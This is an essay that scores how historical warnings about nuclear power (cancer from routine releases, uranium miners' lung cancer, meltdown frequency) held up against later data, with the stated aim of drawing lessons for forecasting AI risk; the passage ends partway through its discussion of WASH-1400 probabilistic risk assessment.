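# How Warnings About Nuclear Power Turned Out, and What They Teach About Forecasting AI Risk

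## What did opponents of nuclear power warn of, and how can a warning be scored?

Nuclear power plants turn the heat of splitting atoms into electricity. The United States opened the field to private companies in 1954, orders for reactors surged there in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1970s a national movement was trying to stop them. Its members warned of cancer, ruinous accidents, waste that nobody knew how to store, and bombs. The industry and the government agency that supported it answered that the risks were small. Decades of operation have since tested both sides' claims, which is unusual for an argument about a dangerous technology. This makes the episode relevant to present warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, which nobody can yet check against an outcome. Checking the nuclear warnings takes only a little physics and a fair way to score them.

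### Heat that does not switch off

In a reactor, a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus and splits it. This process, called fission, releases heat and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Water carries the heat away, and steam drives a turbine. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting rods that absorb neutrons, but the fragments of split uranium are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power, or about 200 megawatts in a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. A day later it is a bit under 1 percent.

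Nuclear fuel needs cooling long after the reactor shuts down. If a pipe breaks and the water drains away, an emergency core cooling system has to pump in more. If that fails too, the fuel overheats and melts or breaks up, which engineers call core damage and is commonly called a meltdown. Even then, the public is harmed only if radioactive material gets out of the plant. The last barrier is the containment, a massive building around the reactor.

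Experts trusted the containment of the small early reactors to hold whatever happened to the core, but they lost that confidence as reactors got larger. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the US regulator's own history, describes utilities ordering plants that would generate 800 to 1,100 megawatts of electricity when operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. In 1967 a government task force acknowledged that if emergency cooling failed in one of these larger plants, the melting core could breach the containment. From then on, the public's safety depended heavily on emergency cooling that nobody had tested at full scale.

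### Dose, and the straight line

A dose is the amount of radiation a person receives. Physicists measure the energy absorbed in grays (one gray is one joule per kilogram of tissue) and the likely harm in sieverts, which weight that energy by the type of radiation. Milligrays and millisieverts, which are thousandths of these units, are more practical. Older American documents use rem, and 1 millisievert equals 100 millirem. *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy and Its Impact* (Calabrese, 2023) gives natural background radiation in most places as about 0.5 to 2 millisieverts a year.

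Large doses cause cancer; the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki leave no doubt about it. The evidence is good above roughly 1,000 millisieverts. A power plant's neighbours receive a tiny fraction of that, and to get from one to the other, regulators draw a straight line. This is the linear no-threshold model: cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, and no dose is free of risk. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a defender of nuclear power, worked through the arithmetic in Reason's *Radiation Fantasies*. If 10,000 millisieverts give a 15 percent risk of cancer, then 1,000 give 1.5 percent, 100 give 0.15 percent, and so on down. (Official estimates have risen since, to about 5 percent for 1,000 millisieverts.)

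Small risks add up over large populations. If a million people each receive 1 millisievert, the model yields 50 deaths, at a risk of 5 percent per 1,000 millisieverts. These projected deaths are calculated, and no death register could confirm them, because about 200,000 of the million will die of cancer anyway.

Critics and officials both estimated the harm from low doses of radiation by extending a straight line down from the harm seen at high doses. John Gofman, the most prominent critic on radiation, conceded in 1969 that the solid human data came from doses of about 1,000 milligrays and that he was extrapolating downward. The official committees did the same, as Cohen pointed out in Reason, though they thought the line more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it. Calabrese rejects the model altogether, but in 1970 the two sides mainly disagreed about how steep the line was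 and what doses people would really get.

### The critics

Gofman was hard to dismiss because he was both a chemist and a physician, and as a student he had discovered uranium-233 with Glenn Seaborg. By 1969 Seaborg chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of nuclear energy, and Gofman ran radiation health research at an AEC-funded laboratory. That October he and his colleague Arthur Tamplin attacked the limit on the population's average dose, 1.7 millisieverts a year. They calculated that if every American received that dose, 16,000 more people would get cancer each year, and they soon doubled the estimate. According to Calabrese, the limit originated with a panel of geneticists who were concerned with inherited defects and made no estimate for cancer. Gofman and Tamplin asked for the limit to be cut to a tenth, and later for no radioactive releases at all.

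Ernest Sternglass, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, thought nuclear power was already killing people. *Infant Mortality and Nuclear Power Generation* (Sternglass, 1970) compared infant deaths in Illinois, home of the Dresden reactor, with those in New York. The two states had nearly equal rates in 1958. Illinois did worse after Dresden's releases of radioactive gas jumped in the mid-1960s, and Sternglass attributed about 2,500 infant deaths over ten years to the reactor's normal operation. He wanted it shut, along with others of its type. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Critique of "Infant Mortality and Nuclear Power Generation"* disputed his dose estimates and mortality figures. Sternglass also blamed fallout from bomb tests for some 400,000 infant deaths, but Tamplin, a fellow critic of nuclear power, reworked the estimate and arrived at 4,000 at most.

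The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) began in 1969 as a protest against the misuse of technology and soon turned to reactors. Its work on them was led by Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later won a Nobel Prize, and Daniel Ford, UCS's executive director from 1972 to 1979. Their complaint concerned emergency cooling, which government researchers in Idaho had tested in late 1970 and early 1971 on a model core nine inches long, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Steam pressure blocked the incoming water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break that had drained the model. A real core is twelve feet long and the model differed from it in other ways, so the test could not show what would happen in a working plant. But nobody had predicted the result, and that cast doubt on the calculations behind every licence. The AEC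 responded with interim rules, which UCS called "operationally vague and meaningless". Walker and Wellock report that scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the doubts.

In *How Safe Are Nuclear Power Plants?* Ford still finds nuclear energy appealing in principle, if someone solves the waste problem, and blames the industry's shortcuts and lax regulation for spoiling it. His warning is conditional, meaning that it describes what will happen if a stated policy or practice continues.

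Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, brought the scattered opposition together at two Washington conferences called Critical Mass, in 1974 and 1975. Social scientists from Oak Ridge National Laboratory described the meetings in *Critical mass* and noticed that the complaints had spread well beyond engineering, into economics, politics and morals. Nader talked mostly about accidents. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted down in 1979, The Evening Sentinel quoted him on "the real risk of one or more major atomic power disasters in this country", with death and disease for hundreds of thousands of people. He thought the only way to avoid that risk was to shut the industry down.

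Amory Lovins, a physicist who represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain, worried about proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. A large reactor produces 200 to 250 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to a 1974 account in the Federation of American Scientists' archive, and a bomb needs less than ten. In *Energy Strategy* (1976), Lovins proposed that the United States phase out its reactors and help other countries do the same. He thought this could go far to control proliferation, "perhaps to eliminate it entirely", though he granted that nobody could be certain. His position had hardened by 1980, when *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs*, which he co-wrote for *Foreign Affairs*, called an effective nonproliferation policy "impossible with continued commitments to nuclear power".

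### The promoters

The 1954 law made the AEC responsible for building weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from it. The agency's best-remembered assurance is its chairman Lewis Strauss's 1954 remark that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Walker and Wellock call this a flight of fancy that neither the agency nor the industry shared. They are the regulator's historians and may be kind to its predecessor, but officials did speak with some care, at least about accidents. Clifford Beck, a senior AEC regulator, told Congress in 1967, "No one really expects such an accident," but added that nobody could say with full certainty that it would not happen. Harold Price, the director of regulation, said in 1971 that absolute safety was impossible to guarantee, but that he was confident in the new cooling rules.

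Seaborg was less guarded, declaring that next to coal, nuclear power came out "looking like Mr. Clean". The AEC also failed to live up to its more careful statements. While its staff worked out what the Idaho tests meant, the agency tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In 1975 an official study estimated that reactors posed far less risk than fires, dam failures or air crashes.

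### What there is to score

Seven warnings recur often enough to check, and the promoters had an answer to most of them.

- **Cancer near plants.** Routine releases from working reactors would cause cancer, or infant deaths, among the neighbours. The AEC replied that the whole nation could not possibly receive the dose that its rules allowed at a plant's fence.
- **Harm to uranium miners.** Miners breathe radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ore, and in badly ventilated mines they breathe a great deal of it.
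- **Core damage.** Reactors would melt down more often than their builders expected.
- **Mass casualties.** A bad accident would kill or sicken people by the thousands, or the hundreds of thousands.
- **Waste.** Spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and nobody had a working repository. For Cohen, in *Nuclear Power*, this was a "technically trivial" problem that the activists themselves kept unsolved.
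- **Sabotage and war.** Terrorists might attack a plant or steal material for a bomb, and an army might shell one. Cohen thought such a theft extremely difficult and the loot of little use.
- **Proliferation.** Civilian programmes would hand more states the means to make weapons. Many advocates of nuclear power answered, by Lovins's account, that if the United States did not export the technology, others would.

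Each of these warnings combines several claims, and some can prove right while others prove wrong. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the hazard exists, how often it occurs, how much harm it does when it occurs, and what condition the warning depends on.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a hazard exists. Frequency has to be measured as a rate, and for accidents the natural unit is the reactor-year, one reactor operating for one year. A bare count of accidents would mislead, because both sides expected far more reactors than anyone built. In *Is There A Nuclear Blast In Your Future?*, Nader wrote of thirty American plants growing to a projected 1,000, but the country ended up with about a hundred. Claims about harm have to be checked against the same kind of figure, since projected deaths and recorded deaths are different quantities. Where a forecaster gave a number,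 the error can be expressed as a factor, such as ten times too high or three times too low. If the condition a warning depended on stopped holding, the absence of harm counts neither for the warning nor against it. The promoters' assurances can be divided into the same parts. Beck, for example, conceded that the hazard existed and was reassuring only about its frequency.

The dispute over "thermal pollution" in the late 1960s shows how the method scores a warning that was partly right. Power plants cooled their steam with river or lake water and returned it 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, which critics said would hurt fish. The hazard was real and constant at any plant without cooling equipment, and it was worse at nuclear plants than at coal plants, which waste less heat. But the critics overstated the harm. *Sports Illustrated* wrote of plants "frying fish or cooking waterways wholesale",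 in an article that Walker and Wellock judge distorted and exaggerated. Utilities then found cooling towers cheaper than lawsuits and delays, and by 1971 most new plants on inland waters included cooling systems, so the condition behind the warning no longer held at those plants.

### Where the scoring gets difficult

The anti-nuclear movement never issued a collective forecast. Williams, in *Political Legitimacy and the Dynamics of Anti-Nuclear Protest in America*, divides it into groups that lobbied and went to licensing hearings, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists and Critical Mass, and groups that occupied building sites and wanted a decentralised society. Much of what the groups that occupied sites said was not a prediction. The scientists mostly worked alone. Cohen counts no more than a dozen, each with a separate issue, and few were willing to back another in public. Warnings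 therefore have to be scored as individual people's claims, and combining those scores into a verdict on "the opponents" requires some arbitrary choices about whom to include.

People also tend to remember the boldest statements. Gofman's remark that building a nuclear plant is "premeditated random murder" survives partly because Cohen put it at the head of an article against him. Opponents of nuclear power have used Strauss's prediction of electricity too cheap to meter in the same way. Scoring only the famous quotations would make both sides look foolish, so the more sober statements, where they exist, are a better test.

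Some warnings cannot be proven wrong. Suppose a critic expects one meltdown in every 1,000 reactor-years. If that were right, the chance of 3,000 reactor-years passing without one would be about 5 percent (*e* to the power of minus 3), so such a record would be evidence against the forecast. But a warning of "one or more major atomic power disasters" has no rate or date, so no quiet period, however long, can refute it. The same is true of Lovins's (1976) *Nuclear Spread* letter, which urged Americans to act "before our clients start passing the bombs". Promoters of nuclear power, who regarded a major accident as "nearly incredible", in Walker and Wellock's phrase, often gave no rate or date either. We can credit such statements for naming a hazard or mark them down for denying one, but we can't credit them for predicting its frequency, even after a disaster occurs.

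## Did reactors in normal operation cause cancer?

The predicted amount of cancer near plants is the dose that people receive multiplied by the amount of cancer caused per unit of dose. The critics' best-known calculation was roughly right about the harm per unit of dose but assumed far more exposure than the plants produced.

### Gofman and Tamplin's arithmetic

A 1956 report by geneticists led to the permitted dose of 1.7 millisieverts a year. The geneticists wanted nobody to receive more than 100 millisieverts of man-made radiation over a 30-year reproductive generation. According to Calabrese, they assumed that medical radiation already accounted for half of that, which left 50 millisieverts, or about 1.7 a year.

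Gofman and Tamplin calculated that someone who received the permitted dose from birth to age 30 would accumulate 50 millisieverts. They assumed that every 10 millisieverts raises the cancer rate by 1 percent, so 50 would raise it by 5 percent. About 280 in every 100,000 Americans got cancer each year, so a 5 percent increase would add 14 cases per 100,000. Among the roughly 100 million Americans over 30, that would mean 14,000 extra cancers a year if they had all received that dose. Gofman and Tamplin added 2,000 for the greater sensitivity of small children, which brought the total to 16,000. Calabrese finds no biological basis for that addition.

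The estimate depends almost entirely on the 1 percent figure. It rose to 32,000 when they decided that 500 millisieverts, rather than 1,000, would double the cancer rate. Later estimates for the same exposure ranged from 9,428 to 104,259 deaths a year, depending mostly on how long the extra risk was assumed to last.

Gofman took these numbers to the Senate, and in January 1970 the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare asked for a review of the limits. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences carried it out. The National Academies' *Somatic Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (1972), which gives the committee's findings on cancer, used the same straight line from high doses to low ones, calling it "the only workable approach" to a numerical estimate. The committee calculated that if the whole population received the permitted dose, between 3,000 and 15,000 more people would die of cancer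 each year, most likely 5,000 to 7,000.

Those are deaths, whereas the original 16,000 was for cases. The committee expected about twice as many cases as deaths, so its best estimate corresponds to 10,000 to 14,000 cases. Gofman and Tamplin's first figure was therefore a little high, by a factor of 1.6 at most. Their later figures were much too high. The committee took the 32,000 to mean deaths, which makes it about five times the committee's best estimate, and 104,000 is well over ten times that estimate.

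Gofman and Tamplin overestimated the cancer risk from radiation partly because they relied on too low an estimate of the dose to patients' stomachs. They drew on records of people whose doctors had irradiated their spines to treat a form of arthritis, and they used a published estimate that the stomach had received only 7 percent of the dose to the spinal marrow. The committee reworked that estimate and found that the stomach had received at least four times as much. Since the larger dose had produced the same number of stomach cancers, each unit of dose must have done less harm than Gofman and Tamplin thought. The committee also rejected their assumption that radiation before birth raises a person's cancer risk for life, though it agreed that the young are more sensitive to radiation.

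Later evidence has been more favorable to the first estimate. At the current risk figure of about a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer per 1,000 millisieverts, giving 200 million people 1.7 millisieverts each per year would cause about 17,000 deaths a year. Calabrese quotes contemporaries who thought Gofman's risk figures were far too high, including a biostatistician at the National Cancer Institute who said they were off by a factor of ten. But in 1970 most of the evidence from the bomb survivors was not yet available, and there were no good data on people who received their dose slowly.

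### What the workers' dosimeters show

The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) follows 309,932 people in France, Britain and the United States who wore radiation monitors at work. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* (Daniels, Bertke and colleagues, 2024) reports that their average cumulative dose was 17.7 milligrays. (For gamma rays, which made up most of the dose, one milligray is equivalent to one millisievert.) By the end of follow-up, 28,089 of the workers had died of solid cancers, meaning cancers other than leukaemia and similar blood diseases.

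The study compares workers who received higher doses with workers of the same country, sex, age and social class who received lower doses. A comparison with the general public would make workers look safe whatever their dose, because people with jobs are healthier. The study found an excess relative rate of 0.52 per gray (90 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.77), meaning that a dose of one gray raises the death rate from solid cancer by 52 percent. At the average worker's dose, the increase is a little under 1 percent, or about 250 of the 28,089 deaths. Smoking could distort the result if workers with higher doses also smoked more, but leaving out lung cancer lowers the figure only to 0.46.

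Gofman and Tamplin's 1 percent per 10 millisieverts can be expressed the same way, as an excess relative rate of 1 per gray. That is about twice the INWORKS value, and the version behind the 32,000 figure is about four times the INWORKS value. *Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure* (Leuraud, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier estimates of 0.32 to 0.37 per gray for male atomic bomb survivors exposed at working age, which would make the 1969 assumption about three times too high. The assumption was a respectable guess given how little data existed in 1969.

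### The dose that people did not get

The Atomic Energy Commission calculated the radiation doses that people in the surrounding area received from 1964 to 1966 from gas released by Dresden, the Illinois reactor that Sternglass blamed for infant deaths. In the worst of those years, people within ten miles in the most exposed direction received an average of 0.025 millisieverts. In Chicago, the figure was about 0.0004. Natural background radiation in Illinois gives people between 0.46 and 1.1 millisieverts a year.

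Dresden was a dirty plant by the standards of the time. Sternglass himself noted that pressurised-water reactors, which keep the water around the fuel separate from the steam that drives the turbine, typically released a ten-thousandth as much gas. He also quoted the AEC's estimate of the average American's dose from all reactors, 0.00001 millisieverts a year. The permitted dose was 170,000 times higher. Gofman and Tamplin's own method, applied to the AEC's estimate instead of the permitted dose, gives about one extra cancer every ten years in the whole United States.

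The AEC had an interest in a low figure, and its estimate of the average dose may be somewhat low. The dose from Dresden alone to the 6.6 million people living within 50 miles is enough to produce a national average of about that size. The industry also expected to grow enormously. *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography* (Garrison, Morton and Norman) reports that the AEC was proposing 1,000 to 2,000 reactors. But even a hundredfold increase in the average dose would cause only nine or ten extra cancers a year, at a time when the country had more than half a million annually.

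Gofman and Tamplin calculated the cancer toll if everyone received the radiation dose the rules allowed. Nobody received that much, so the absence of those cancers neither confirms nor refutes the calculation, and the Academy's review largely supported its first version. But many people heard it as a forecast of what power plants would do to the country, and read that way, it was wrong by a factor of at least thousands.

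The AEC correctly replied that the nation could not possibly receive the permitted dose, but this was a poor argument for keeping the limit. In 1966 even Dresden, a dirty plant, released only 3.3 percent of the gas its licence permitted, so it would have met a release limit ten times stricter. The Academy's committee wanted the average dose kept as low as practicable, and emission limits tightened in the 1970s.

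### Sternglass's counties

Gofman and Tamplin projected deaths from a model, whereas Sternglass claimed to have found actual deaths in the vital statistics. If he was right, either the doses around Dresden were much larger than the AEC admitted or infants were far more sensitive to radiation than anyone thought, and he argued that both were true.

Sternglass's highest doses, 1.1 to 3.5 millisieverts a year, came from a Public Health Service survey that took ten 45-minute readings directly under the plume of gas. He multiplied the hourly rate by the 8,760 hours in a year. The AEC pointed out that to receive such a dose, a person would have to live outdoors and walk around the plant with the wind, staying under the plume day and night. The Public Health Service's own estimate for the same year was 0.06 millisieverts. Sternglass also used readings from monitors left out for two weeks, but from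 only three of the ten stations, those where the excess over background was larger than the margin of error. Four others showed a smaller excess, and three read below background.

Of the twelve counties in Sternglass's table, only Grundy, where Dresden stands, showed a statistically significant change in infant mortality. The rate there rose by 141 percent between 1964 and 1966, as deaths rose from 7 to 16. With twelve counties, there is nearly an even chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 percent test by luck. Two other nearby counties, which he left out of the table, had significant declines. In Livingston County, to the south, the rate rose by 140 percent, as deaths rose from 6 to 12, but the wind blew from the plant towards Livingston less than a tenth of the time. It blew towards Will County about twice as often, and the rate there rose by 5 percent.

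For Illinois as a whole, the AEC's staff traced the rise in infant mortality from 1963 to 1965 to the non-white population of Chicago. The death rate of white infants in the city, who breathed the same air, did not rise significantly. Sternglass plotted the gap between the infant death rates of Illinois and New York against Dresden's releases and called the association clear. He reported a correlation of 0.92 for the five years from 1963 to 1967, but only 0.43 with 1968 included, which is nowhere near significant with six points.

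The AEC was defending its own programme, so its critique deserves some suspicion, but the National Academies committee, which gave Gofman and Tamplin a fair hearing, was just as severe. It found that Sternglass's correlations depended on "arbitrary selection of data", and that the mouse experiments he cited used strontium doses about 100,000 times larger than people had received from all bomb tests. *Is There a Large Risk of Radiation?* (Shihab-Eldin, Shlyakhter and Wilson, 1992) describes a similar claim by Sternglass about the Indian Point reactor in New York. He compared infant mortality in two years and found that it had risen, but data for the other years show that the rise came before the radioactive releases that supposedly caused it.

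This kind of mistake is called the Feynman trap, after the physicist Richard Feynman, who once told a class he was amazed to have seen a car with the licence plate ARW 357. The odds against that particular plate were 18 million to one, but he had chosen it after seeing it. Some people who resisted Sternglass had good political reasons to welcome him. Joseph Rotblat, a leading campaigner against bomb tests, urged colleagues not to accept bad science in a good cause. Sternglass's warning failed by nearly every measure.

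### Later studies of the neighbours

Epidemiologists have continued to look for extra cancers near plants, but any increase from the known doses would be very hard to detect. A person who spent 50 years in Dresden's most exposed sector, at the 1966 rate, would receive 1.25 millisieverts. At the INWORKS rate, that dose raises the risk of dying of cancer by 0.065 percent of its normal value. To distinguish such an increase from chance, a study would need roughly ten million cancer deaths among people with that dose, and a comparison group identical in every other way. A study that finds no increase can therefore rule out only effects much larger than the known doses would cause. If a study does find an increase, it would need some explanation other than those doses.

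The findings are mixed. *National analysis of cancer mortality and proximity to nuclear power plants* (Alwadi, Alahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies before presenting its own results. Several large studies found no consistent association between cancer and living near a plant, including Seymour Jablon's 1991 survey of cancer deaths across the United States and new cases in two states. British and Canadian studies had similar results. A French study found more bladder cancer than expected, but it examined twelve types of cancer, so one high result could have been due to chance. In South Korea, women near a plant had more than three times the usual rate of thyroid cancer, and men had 1.74 times the usual risk.

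The most awkward result for defenders of nuclear power comes from a 2008 German case-control study, which compared children who had cancer with similar children who didn't, over the years 1980 to 2003. Compared with children who lived further away, children under five who lived within 5 kilometres of a plant had 2.2 times the risk of leukaemia and 1.6 times the risk of solid tumours.

The Academy's 1972 committee used some of the highest coefficients anyone has proposed for children, with leukaemia risk rising 5 percent for every 10 millisieverts received in early childhood and 50 percent for every 10 received in the womb. At those rates, more than doubling the risk would take 240 millisieverts after birth or 24 before it. Even 24 is decades' worth of natural background radiation, received in nine months. The German excess was therefore due to chance or to something other than the plants'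 radiation, unless the releases were hundreds of times larger than anybody recorded or the unborn are hundreds of times more sensitive than the committee assumed. The finding remains unexplained, but it is weak evidence for the original warning.

### 115,586 deaths

In February 2026, *Nature Communications* published the largest claim of harm since Sternglass's. Alwadi and colleagues examined US cancer deaths from 2000 to 2018 in every county within 200 kilometres of a working plant. They gave each county a proximity score by adding up the inverse of its distance to each plant. A county 50 kilometres from one plant and 100 from another scores 1/50 plus 1/100, about the same as a county 33 kilometres from a single plant. They averaged the scores over ten years and adjusted for county figures on income, education, race, smoking, body weight and access to doctors, among other things.

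Counties with higher proximity scores had more cancer deaths. The relative risk reached 1.20 for men aged 65 to 74 in the closest counties. The model's national estimate is 115,586 cancer deaths attributable to proximity, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 56,964 to 173,326. The paper states that its design cannot establish causation and that the formula used to calculate the total assumes it.

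The paper contains no measurements of radiation, so it does not test whether the dose could account for the deaths. The 115,586 deaths are 1.55 percent of the 7,447,016 cancer deaths among adults aged 35 and over in these counties during the period. At the INWORKS rate, raising the cancer death rate by that much would take an average dose of about 30 milligrays per resident, or 20 at the upper end of the INWORKS confidence interval. The highest relative risk, 1.20, would take 385 milligrays at the INWORKS rate.

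| Dose | Millisieverts |
|---|---|
| Average American, all reactors, per year (AEC figure, about 1970) | 0.00001 |
| Chicago, from Dresden, 1966 | 0.0004 |
| Most exposed direction within ten miles of Dresden, 1966 | 0.025 |
| Natural background in Illinois, per year | 0.46–1.1 |
| Permitted average for the population in 1969, per year | 1.7 |
| Average INWORKS worker, cumulative | 17.7 |
| Needed on average to explain the 115,586 deaths, cumulative | 30 |
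| Needed to explain the highest relative risk, cumulative | 385 |

The average resident of these counties, many of which are more than 100 kilometres from a plant, would need a dose 70 percent larger than that of the average nuclear worker. The most exposed people living near the Dresden plant would take 1,200 years to accumulate that dose. The Dresden figures are old and mostly calculated, but no plausible correction would close a gap this large. An extra 30 millisieverts from plants over 30 years would roughly double natural background radiation over much of the country, and ordinary monitoring equipment would detect it.

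The proximity score is also an odd substitute for dose. It treats all plants alike, although releases have differed by a factor of ten thousand between types of reactor. It also falls too slowly with distance. In the AEC's figures, the dose north-east of Dresden falls about seventyfold between the first ten miles and the zone 40 to 50 miles out, while the inverse of the distance falls about ninefold. *Residential proximity to nuclear power plants and cancer incidence in Massachusetts*, which covers the same years, also found more cancer near plants, but negligible risk beyond about 25 kilometres. A hazard that local seems unlikely to produce a national toll of 100,000 or more.

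A more likely explanation is that counties near plants differ from other counties in ways that the adjustments missed. Companies put reactors near water and customers, and the highest scores are in the Midwest, the Northeast and parts of the Southeast. A leftover difference of 1.5 percent in cancer deaths would not be surprising. Checking whether the same counties had more cancer before their plants opened would test this explanation, but the records begin in 2000, after most of the plants opened.

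Many of the study's loudest critics have a stake in nuclear power. *Nuclear power plant proximity study sparks controversy* (2026) collects their responses in Nuclear News. The American Nuclear Society, the profession's association, publishes Nuclear News, and the society's chief executive called the study "unworthy of any serious consideration". Another critic, Amir Bahadori, runs a university programme in nuclear engineering. He criticised the team for not doing a rough check against other studies' estimates, and the arithmetic above supports his criticism.

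Amy Berrington de Gonzalez, a cancer epidemiologist, has no such obvious interest. She objected that the effect is much too large for the doses around plants. She also objected that radiation usually does more harm to people exposed young, while this study found its strongest associations among older adults. Her point about size is decisive. Her point about age is weaker, because INWORKS found, if anything, larger effects from doses received after 35, though the difference could easily be chance. Petros Koutrakis, who co-wrote the study, replied that exposure is self-evidently higher closer to a source, which is true but doesn't establish how high it is.

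### The miners

Uranium miners were exposed to far more radiation than the plants' neighbours, and the warning was right about them. The radon they breathed decays into radioactive particles that lodge in the lungs. These give off alpha radiation, which deposits its energy over a very short distance and does more damage for the same absorbed dose. The National Academies committee estimated that alpha radiation is five to ten times as effective as X-rays in causing cancer. Receiving the dose slowly may reduce the harm from X-rays and gamma rays, but it doesn't seem to help much with alpha radiation.

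By 1972 the excess of lung cancer among miners was clear enough that the committee asked how the risk from mining combined with the risk from smoking. Mining appeared to multiply a man's risk by the same factor whether he smoked or not. Smokers already had a much higher risk, so the same factor meant many more deaths among them. People who wanted to play down the hazard of mining could also blame the deaths on smoking.

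The nuclear industry's clearest cancer toll in normal operation was among its own workers in uranium mines, although most of the public argument was about people who lived near reactors. Researchers could count the deaths in a known group of heavily exposed miners and relate them to conditions underground, so they didn't have to extrapolate down from the doses at Hiroshima. The warning about the mines was also conditional, because it applied to badly ventilated ones, but that condition had held for years, unlike the one in Gofman and Tamplin's calculation.

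### The dispute over low doses

Scientists still disagree about whether the straight line holds down to zero dose. The 1972 committee explained why the line could overstate or understate the risk of low doses. Cells can repair damage that arrives slowly, which would make low doses less harmful than the line implies, and the committee did not rule out that they carry no risk. But high doses kill some cells that might otherwise have become cancerous, so a line drawn from high doses could understate the risk of low ones.

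In 1992 Shihab-Eldin and colleagues compared several exposed groups and found a clearly visible excess of cancer only among the bomb survivors. INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers, has since found an excess in people who received their doses over years, and its estimate of the risk per unit of dose is no lower than the estimate from the survivors. This is evidence against the idea that a dose is much safer when it is spread out. No study of people could detect an effect at a hundredth of a millisievert, so Calabrese and other opponents of the linear model can still maintain that the risk at that dose is zero.

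The risk to people living near a normally operating reactor is small whether or not the linear model is right. At the model's rate of 5 percent per 1,000 millisieverts, a year in Dresden's most exposed sector carried about a one in 800,000 chance of a fatal cancer. The chance may be zero if the model is wrong, and is one in 80,000 if the model understates the risk tenfold.

The dispute matters more for regulation. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator, proposed to keep the linear model but drop the rule that follows from it, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA requires operators to reduce doses as far as is reasonable, even below the dose limits. It has shaped American practice for 50 years and spread around the world, according to ABC News (*As Trump boosts nuclear power*, 2026). The commission argues that the change would bring more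 clarity, but Pappas warns that people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than now (*How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, 2026). At the end of August the change was still a proposal (Brumfiel, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026).

Keeping the model while dropping the rule is consistent. Even if every dose carries some risk, the smallest risks may not be worth the money it takes to remove them. But the toll from working reactors has been low largely because plants have stayed far below their limits. If operators no longer have to try to do so, doses could drift up towards the permitted level, and Gofman and Tamplin set out in 1969 to calculate the harm at that level.

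## How often did reactor cores melt, and whose forecast was closest?

The critics' other main claim was that reactors would melt down more often than their builders expected. They were right, although they rarely gave a number. Judged by the worldwide record so far, the official 1975 estimate was too low by a factor of about four. But people who extrapolated from the latest accident tended to estimate too high, sometimes by a larger factor. The closest estimates date from the early 1980s, and one of them came from the industry.

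### Multiplying failures

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of commercial reactors. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took three years and cost about four million dollars. His team had to calculate the meltdown rate rather than measure it, because American water-cooled reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a meltdown. Even if cores melted on average once every 100 reactor-years, there would have been a 14 percent chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time.

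The calculation uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. *Failing the Grade*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists (Lochbaum 2000), includes the tree for a small pipe break in a boiling water reactor. Its branches cover whether the chain reaction stops, whether the high-pressure pumps can replace the escaping water, and, if they can't, whether operators can lower the pressure enough for other pumps to take over. Some paths end with a safe reactor and others with a damaged core.

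Analysts use a fault tree to find the probability at each branch. They start from the failure of a whole system, work back to the combinations of stuck valves, dead batteries and human mistakes that could cause it, and estimate how often each occurs.

Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that accident. If a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the high-pressure pumps fail one time in 100, and the backup fails one time in 50, that path damages the core once in 5 million reactor-years. Adding the frequencies of all the paths that end in a damaged core gives the core damage frequency.

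Rasmussen's team considered two broad routes to a melt. In one, a break drains the cooling water and emergency cooling fails. In the other, a disturbance such as a loss of outside power requires a shutdown, and then either the shutdown system or the removal of decay heat fails. The team estimated that the two routes combined would cause one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a one in 200 chance each year for the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980. It gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, so the range runs from one melt per 4,000 reactor-years to one per 100,000.

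### What the trees left out

Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes a 1966 General Electric calculation that put the chance of catastrophic failure at one in a million per year. The reactor had three major subsystems, each expected to fail once in a hundred years, and the company multiplied the three probabilities. Rasmussen's team refined the method but did not remove the difficulty. In 2011, a tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at Japan's Fukushima plant at once. If each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing exactly 12 of them that year would have been about one in 100 billion.

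Analysts can also miss a path. The core damage frequency includes only the paths they identified, so each missing path makes it too low.

Lochbaum, the nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected to the assumptions behind the numbers. The risk studies that plant owners submitted in the 1990s assumed that plants complied with safety requirements and were soundly designed, although owners reported more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems a year. The studies also assumed that the steel vessel around the core would never fail. Rasmussen's team made nearly the same assumption in WASH-1400, judging vessel failure too unlikely to affect the total.

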